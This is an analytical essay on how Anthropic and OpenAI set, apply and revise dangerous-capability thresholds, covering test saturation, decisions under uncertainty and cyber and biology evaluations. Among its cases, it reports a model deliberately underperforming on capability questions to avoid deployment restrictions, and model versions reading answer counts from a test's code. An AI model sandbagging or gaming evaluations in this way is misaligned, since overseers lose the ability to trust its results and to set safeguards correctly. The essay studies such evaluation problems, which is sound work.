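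This already affects the higher line. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and often far less. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California also counts later training such as reinforcement learning, so some of these models may be over the line in total. Still, a line at 10^26 could miss several of the most capable models. A line at 10^25 would catch more of them, along with many weaker models whose training used a lot of compute inefficiently.

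Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws relied on ever-larger pretraining while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. A model that thinks longer about each question can do better without further training, so its training compute and pretraining loss stay the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a better guide than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects those gains when they happen in pretraining.

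### From general measures to particular dangers

The measures differ both in how far they extend and in what anyone can infer from them:

| Measure | Does it run out of room? | What a reading implies about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing research staff | Yes, once models can do it | AI research could continue with very little human work |
| Pace of progress | Only when the benchmarks beneath it saturate | New dangers may arrive before developers have tests or safeguards for them |
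| Pretraining loss | Not soon, though it has a floor | The model has a strong base for further training |
| Training compute | No | The developer had the resources to build a capable model |

Training compute comes closest to having no ceiling, but it is the least informative about what a model can do. Loss is more informative and still has plenty of room to fall. The pace of progress is directly relevant to automated research, the danger Anthropic wrote its threshold for. It also affects how long other tests stay useful. Tasks that would stay useful for 20 months at the current pace would last only 10 if the pace doubled.

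None of the four can replace a threshold for biological weapons because, like a general capability index, they may not show what a model can do in one field. If a developer removed all the virology papers from its training data, perhaps a thousandth of the text, the model would become much less useful for making a pathogen, but its compute, its overall loss and its developer's rate of progress would barely change.

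A developer could get closer by measuring loss on a private collection of laboratory protocols. Filtering out the virology papers should raise that loss noticeably, and the measure would keep working after models had solved every question in the virology test. It would not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning or finds with a search tool, and predicting the next word of a protocol is very different from helping a novice whose cells keep dying. But if the loss on protocols fell sharply from one model to the next, the developer would have a reason to start an uplift trial before the new model was finished.

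## Deciding when the tests cannot tell

A developer often has to decide about safeguards after a model has passed the quick tests but before a slower trial can show whether it is dangerous, so the decision depends on what the developer assumes in the meantime.

### Three rules for doubt

The developer can assume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the evidence rules that out, or assume that it has not unless the evidence shows that it has. It can also weigh everything it knows, including expert opinion and experience with the model in use, and go with the more likely answer.

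Suppose 100 models pass a quick test, and 20 of them are past the threshold. The developer also has slower evidence that classifies each model correctly 90% of the time, which is not enough to prove anything about a single model.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed dangers | What a better test would do for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume crossed unless ruled out | 80 | 0 | Free some models from safeguards |
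| Assume not crossed unless shown | 0 | 20 | Only add obligations |
| Weigh all the evidence | 8 | 2 | Help or hurt, depending on the result |

Weighing the evidence produces the fewest mistakes, but misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. Of the 74 models that the slower evidence clears, two are dangerous, or 2.7%. A developer that weighed the evidence would therefore apply protections to all 74 as well, just as one that assumed the worst would.

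The table simplifies the incentives. A developer that has to rule out danger benefits from any test that clears its models, even if the test is too insensitive to detect the danger. If safeguards cost little, the developer may adopt them without testing. A developer that has to act only on proof of danger does best by not testing for it. One that weighs the evidence also chooses which evidence to collect, and outsiders may never hear about a trial it decided not to run.

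### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was following the first rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

Anthropic's trial of weapons planning shows how the rule worked. Opus 4 scored below the pass mark of 70%, but within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had a margin of error of 11 points, and even the top of its range was well below the mark. Specialists who probed both models for dangerous help also placed Sonnet 4 clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic gave Opus 4 extra protection without waiting for proof, and left Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

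Anthropic could act quickly because it had started preparing the safeguards early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began this work even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The company also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic then had less reason to find out whether its models were dangerous in this way. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it still used Opus 4's results for the planning trial and the expert probing, because it had not repeated either on the much stronger Opus 4.6. Skipping them was sensible, since Opus 4.6 was going to get the safeguards anyway, but it meant that the company kept protecting its best models without learning much more about the danger.

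### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI followed the same rule for hacking in February 2026. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI then chose a test for each skill.

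Earlier models had failed at least one of the three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of them, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was High. OpenAI described success on the tests as "necessary but not sufficient", since none of them involved a hardened network monitored by defenders.

The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios on the range of simulated networks, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of runs and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%, a difference of about three runs in 102. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough to be rated High. If the pass mark was between 87% and 90%, which model scored above it could have been due to chance.

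Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. The model solved none. A developer weighing all the evidence might have concluded from this result that the model was probably not High. But the developer could not have ruled High out, because a model can also reach the threshold by being good at finding and exploiting flaws, even if it cannot run a whole operation.

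A model can also score low on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If high scores lead to restrictions, a developer needs to check for deliberate underperformance before relying on a low score to clear a model.

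The distinction between "not ruled out" and "shown" was lost almost immediately in public. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it also quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it the company's first model that "hits" High. Readers of the post would have thought that OpenAI had shown the model was High, when the company had applied that classification as a precaution.

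### Astra in August

Six months later, OpenAI had the same kind of doubt about its higher threshold, Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development.

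In this case, doubt led OpenAI to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many workloads were still paused on 18 August, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but this was at least partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

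OpenAI still did less than its framework required for a model known to be Critical. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but in August OpenAI let work continue wherever the new controls were in place. Developers probably need some middle course like this if they are to act on doubt at all, because a company that had to stop everything whenever it was unsure would be under great pressure to dismiss its doubts.

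### What changed by September

On 1 September, 25 days after saying it was unsure, OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but that score meant little by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task on which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different flaw from 2024 that it remembered.

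OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training cutoff. Astra took control of the software far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real, hardened software, supervised by OpenAI's own experts. The experts could stop the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had broken out of a widely used browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked the model to try again on the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary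 user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

A working attack on real software is much better evidence of a model's ability than a high test score, because the model has used the ability and there is no need to argue about whether the test predicts it. Anthropic has lacked such evidence in biology, where the equivalent demonstration would be a weapon.

One outside result fits less well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved none of the hardest challenges. In one of its successful attacks on a browser engine, the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, was switched off.

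The two sets of test results may differ because Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, or because OpenAI let the model work for longer or with more helpers. The two companies may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's evidence shows that Astra could defeat at least two hardened systems, but the threshold requires "many". OpenAI judged that Astra could defeat many from the evidence of those two, and did not explain how many would have been enough. I still expect most security experts to agree with OpenAI, because a model that can break a leading browser and an operating system in under two days each can probably break others.

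### Sixteen employees

Anthropic followed a different rule for AI research. A score below a set mark would have let it rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, but the model scored just above that mark. If Anthropic had assumed the worst, it would have treated the capability threshold as reached. Instead, it weighed other evidence, mainly a survey of its own staff.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The sample deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates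 of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have produced that unanimous answer even if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 30%. METR considered this a more serious flaw than the small sample, and suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

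Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic originally counted that person as a no. METR, which saw only summaries of these conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the answers that suggest danger tends to correct mistakes that overstate the danger and miss those that understate it. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all 16.

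The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, its opening explained that the answers would help rule that level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. That error would make a survey overstate a model's abilities, which is safer than understating them, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's researchers would make the same error, or whether it applies to a question about whether a model could replace them.

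In May 2026, METR concluded that the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because by then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic turned out to be right, but most of the evidence that convinced METR did not exist when the company released the model.

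### What experts can add

Experts can replace a saturated test in several ways, some much better than others. Experts at OpenAI gave Astra a real task and checked whether it succeeded, so their opinions hardly affected the result. Anthropic's employees had to predict what a model could do after three months of improvements that nobody had made yet.

Experts can also help choose a pass mark when nobody knows what score would be dangerous. For the Critical biology threshold, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about three new tests based on unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model predicts how mutations change a protein's activity. The pass mark was 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40. In another, about which animal viruses can enter which cells, the mark was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and says they were difficult to set. The experts'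 uncertainty matters less while Astra scores this far below the marks, but it will matter a great deal when a model scores close to one, such as 0.58 on the protein test.

Reading what the model did is often more useful than asking for an overall opinion of its abilities, because it can reveal problems that a survey would miss. On an older biology test, for example, OpenAI's reviewers found that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test's code.

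### Months without an incident

METR also treated the absence of major incidents as evidence in another review. In March, METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to cause an incident that people noticed. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous and d the chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident by now. If a harmless model never causes one, a quiet period lowers the probability to

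p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose we put the probability that a model can automate research at 10%. If it can, thousands of people would try to use it that way and some would boast about it, so the chance of seeing evidence within a few months might be 80%. A few months without evidence would then lower the probability to about 2%. For biological weapons, the chance of seeing evidence might be only 10%, because attackers are rare, slow and secretive. The same months without evidence would then lower a 10% probability of danger only to about 9%.

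A lack of reported harm is also harder to interpret when safeguards are in place, because the safeguards may have prevented it. A developer gets this evidence only after releasing the model, so it can support keeping the model available but not releasing it in the first place.

### The zone of ambiguity

A company that adds safeguards when its tests are inconclusive may limit the danger from its own models without convincing anyone else to act. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to take similar steps. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons, where neither the quick tests nor the laboratory trial could show whether the risk was low or high. The company added the safeguards, but because it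 was uncertain itself, it had only "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry.

The decision depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. A company can restrict its own product on a suspicion, but the same evidence may be too little for a government, which usually wants to see the danger demonstrated before it restricts everyone's products.

Anthropic may underrate how much its example achieved. It acknowledges that other companies have added similar filters for biological weapons, and that some governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks. It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, which might have prevented stronger action even if the evidence had been better.

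Ambiguity lasted much longer in biology than in hacking. Anthropic took 16 months and several generations of models to move from doubt about Opus 4 to a firm judgment that one of its models could help people with basic training produce known biological weapons. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's hacking ability in 25 days. OpenAI's evidence was also easier for outsiders to check, because the companies and volunteers who maintain the targeted software could run the attacks themselves. A developer that wants to persuade others should therefore spend more on demonstrations that outsiders can safely repeat and less on additional quick tests.

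### When every model gets the same label

If doubt is enough to trigger a threshold, nearly every later model will trigger it too. Dangerous capabilities are harder to rule out in a stronger model, and the tests that might have ruled them out are already saturated. TechInformed reports that by the time GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity. It released its next major model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with High safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. Users and regulators could not tell from the label that Sol was much better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex.

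Not every model gets the label. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, several months after Opus 4 and kept it under the ordinary safeguards. The objection applies mainly to each company's strongest models, which people most need to tell apart.

A higher threshold can restore the distinction. Sol was High and Astra was Critical, so Astra needed safeguards during development as well as before release. In biology, Astra is High but scores below OpenAI's marks for Critical, so the two thresholds still separate models there.

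This works only while models fail the tests for the higher threshold, and in cybersecurity that lasted six months. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. If OpenAI's next ten models are all better at hacking than Astra, all ten will get the same label, even if the last can do things that the first could not.

Without adding new levels, developers could publish, for each threshold, whether they have ruled out that the model crossed it, are unsure, or have shown that it did, along with a rough probability. GPT-5.3-Codex would have been "unsure" in February, and Astra would have moved from "unsure" to "shown" in September. The safeguards could be the same for "unsure" and "shown", but outsiders would know which models had demonstrated a dangerous ability and which had only scored too high for the tests to rule one out. A company that stayed unsure about model after model would also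 have to explain why it had not found out.

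## Changing a threshold without lowering it

A developer has to revise its thresholds when its models reach the highest level it has defined or saturate its tests. Each revision is also a chance to weaken the thresholds, and outsiders often can't tell whether the developer has.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical virology test promises safeguards for any model that can "significantly help" novices, and treats a score of 60 as the sign that a model can do so. The developer could switch to a harder test with a pass mark of 27, which the earlier linking calculation showed to be equally strict. It could keep the old test and define "significantly help" as doubling novices' success rate. Or it could add safeguards only when a model quadruples that rate. The first two changes are meant to keep the tolerated level of danger the same, while the third raises it.

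These changes look much the same to outsiders, because in each case the developer publishes new wording or a new number and explains that it has learned more about the risk, which is usually true. If the developer replaced a threshold of 60 on the old test with 40 on the harder one, the rule would look stricter, although it would let through models that are more capable.

Adding a definition is the hardest change to judge, because nobody knows exactly what the vague words meant before. The best evidence is how the developer applied them. If the developer had been adding safeguards whenever a model raised novices' success rate by half, defining "significantly" as a doubling would lower the protection while making the text more precise.

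### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026 and published its reasons in a changelog, so outsiders can try to classify the changes.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the trigger provisionally, while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that this level of ability did not call for the stronger safeguards.

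By the original policy's standard, the change accepts more danger, because the same ability led to a weaker response. Anthropic may well have been right that the original policy overestimated the danger, but the changelog gives only the company's new belief, without the evidence behind it.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced tests named in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far from each threshold. The new requirement covers the same danger and is in principle more demanding, because under the old rule a model that failed the listed tests counted as below the threshold even if the list had missed something. But outsiders could have checked a listed test, and they have no good way to check whether this year's argument is as strong as last year's. Dropping the sixfold safety buffer had a similar effect.

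Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time it built models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added the threshold about state weapons programmes, so the policy covered more dangers. But without the old promise, a model could reach one level before the company had defined the tests for the next.

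In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded attacks by any sophisticated insider and by anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic justified the change by saying that its threat model centred on ordinary users, not on theft by employees.

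That change allows more danger from theft, even if the reasoning is sound. The timing is the larger problem, because an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about insiders or realised it would not be ready for them by the release date.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, from February 2026, made two very different changes. Earlier versions listed the safeguards that future levels would require. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and instead described what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. For known biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This states the purpose of the safeguards more clearly but leaves more room for disagreement about whether they are good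 enough.

Anthropic also gave up its promise to meet that standard alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready. Since version 3.0, the most ambitious safeguards have been recommendations to the whole industry.

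This clearly accepts more danger, and Anthropic is fairly open about it. It writes that the old policy aimed to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic no longer promises to pause when rivals are pushing ahead, which is when such a promise is most useful, though its worry about leaving the field to careless rivals is reasonable. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which is somewhat reassuring but not a commitment.

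Readers have to work out for themselves which old promises survived the rewrite. Anthropic's page of policy versions provides a redline, a copy that marks every change, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which contain some of the largest changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly all of the text, so a table matching each old promise with its replacement would be more useful.

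In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The current wording is much more specific than the 2025 threshold about state programmes. It describes the team, the scale of the weapon, the kind of specialist the model would replace, and the AI tools to assume in the comparison. It also describes a partly different danger:

- A model that greatly speeds up a state programme, but cannot replace a leading specialist, could be past the 2025 threshold and below the current one.
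- A model that replaces such a specialist for a private team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would be past the current threshold. It might add little to a state programme that already employs such people.

The threshold therefore became stricter for some models and looser for others. The only way to tell whether it went up or down overall is to apply both versions to the same models. The section on the change in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report would be a natural place to publish this comparison.

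### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's 2025 revision loosened its release rule less than it seemed to. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. But the old rating described a model with its safeguards on, while the new one describes its underlying ability. A model that could help make a weapon but was trained to refuse might have been rated Medium under the old system and High under the new one, and OpenAI could have released it under either.

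The new method is better because repeating a capability test on a model with safeguards mostly measures whether it refuses direct questions, which reveals little about what someone with a jailbreak could get from it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, agrees that the change fixed a serious confusion.

The critique is less favorable about the wording of the thresholds. The High threshold for biology covers help that "enables" novices to create known threats. According to the critique, this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI could later choose any figure in that range and call it a clarification, although the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. The requirement for safeguards is just as vague, since they only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

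The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers with thresholds. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. The critique supports the removal but expresses some concern about models that manipulate or deceive. A model could now become far more persuasive without triggering any of the framework's safeguards, so OpenAI did accept more risk from this danger.

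If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the most controversial addition allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

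Staying ahead of a rival is a weak condition by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. According to the critique, it is doubtful that OpenAI would keep its word, but a public promise is still better than none, partly because the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to making a significant effort to catch up if a competitor adopts a significantly better protection at a cost Anthropic could match, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

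In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't manage to. Most of the framework still dated from 2023 when OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and released it two days later with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

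OpenAI classified Astra before changing the threshold's wording, so nobody can accuse it of rewriting the threshold to get the model a lower rating. But this order also meant that OpenAI had to decide which safeguards were good enough at Critical when the model was already finished and waiting for release.

### How to revise a threshold

A developer can defend a new threshold by applying the old and new rules to the same models. Exam boards, which often replace their tests, defend new standards by comparing them with the old ones, as the College Board did when it published conversion tables for the recentred SAT.

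Suppose it keeps four reference models, A to D, and proposes to replace the pass mark of 60 with a mark of 40 on the harder test:

| Model | Score on old test | Safeguards under old rule (60) | Score on new test | Safeguards under new rule (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | No | 9 | No |
| B | 58 | No | 25 | No |
| C | 66 | Yes | 34 | No |
| D | 90 | Yes | 78 | Yes |

A mark of 40 would remove model C's safeguards. With a mark of 27, all four models would get the same result as before. If the developer still wants 40, it has to argue openly that the old rule was wrong about C, perhaps because an uplift trial found that C gave novices no useful help. That might be a good argument, and outsiders would know it was about C.

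The reference models should stay the same between revisions, so that the developer can't quietly drop an inconvenient one like C. Several of them should be close to the threshold. With these four, any mark from 26 to 34 gives the same results, so a developer could raise the mark from 27 to 34 without changing any row of the table. The developer should also compare each new rule with the original one, to catch gradual drift.

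A comparison of the old and new thresholds has to cover both whether a model has reached the threshold and what the developer must then do. When Anthropic turned self-copying into a checkpoint, a table of which models had reached that level would have looked the same before and after unless it also listed the required response.

If no model has reached the threshold yet, every row will be "No" under both rules. The developer can then use written cases, like the two imaginary models whose results differ under the old and new thresholds for novel weapons. Anthropic did something like this in July 2026, when it explained how its AI research threshold would apply if progress were steady or slowing.

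The developer should then publish which of its past decisions would have been different under the new rule. A good example to follow is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. The archive keeps the goal's original wording from February 2026, its target date of January 2027, and the date in October when Anthropic met it. An archive of thresholds could also list the models that each version covered.

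A developer should set the dates for reviewing its thresholds before it knows how its next model will score. Otherwise, it could revise them in the week before a release, when it has the most to gain from a lenient threshold. Models already in testing should stay under the old threshold unless the new one is stricter.

Someone other than the developer should approve any loosening of a threshold. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. A developer should be free to tighten a threshold immediately, because waiting for approval could be dangerous if the change were urgent. When a change makes a threshold stricter for some models and looser for others, as with novel weapons, both versions could apply until the outside body decides.

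Anthropic and OpenAI already take some of these steps:

| Step | Required by their policies? | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the old and new rules to the same models | No | METR compared models' results on its old and new task suites |
| Keep a fixed set of reference models | No | Epoch AI fixes its index with two reference models |
| Publish which past decisions would change | No | Anthropic publishes its reasons and keeps old versions online |
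| Set review dates in advance | Partly | OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, but can change it at any time |
| Get outside approval | No | Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; OpenAI's leadership decides, and its board can overrule it |

Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed its procedures. That review does not cover whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

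### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they set and assess their thresholds and to review their frameworks every year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later. Anthropic's rule is stricter, since it publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its framework requirements closely follow California's.

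These laws can still limit what a company achieves by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that covers its legal duties, counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both figures are far below those in the company's own safety framework, and they would not change if OpenAI raised its own. The legal document also covers manipulation because the European code does, although OpenAI had dropped it from its own thresholds along with the rest of persuasion. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and lists no levels of danger for it.

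The EU's code of practice is more demanding about the thresholds themselves. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They have to define measurable tiers of risk for each of the main dangers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the code, gives an example of a tier for hacking, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Signatories also have to reassess their frameworks at least once a year and record how and why they changed them.

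The code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and this requirement matters more as tests saturate. Once the model reaches the ceiling of every hacking test, the developer has to either build a harder test or treat the next tier as reached and define another above it. Without this requirement, the developer could stop adding tiers once the model reached the top one.

OpenAI's legal framework from May has three tiers for hacking, and the third uses the same definition as Critical. In September, OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical. This put the model in the top tier, so the company needed a fourth to meet the code's requirement.

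A developer could satisfy the code's wording by adding a tier so extreme that it never expects a model to reach it. But developers are poor judges of what is out of reach. The 2025 critique described OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking as sounding "extremely high", and Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version. The code also calls for companies to estimate when they will reach higher tiers, so a regulator could object if a company expected to take decades to reach the only tier left above its models.
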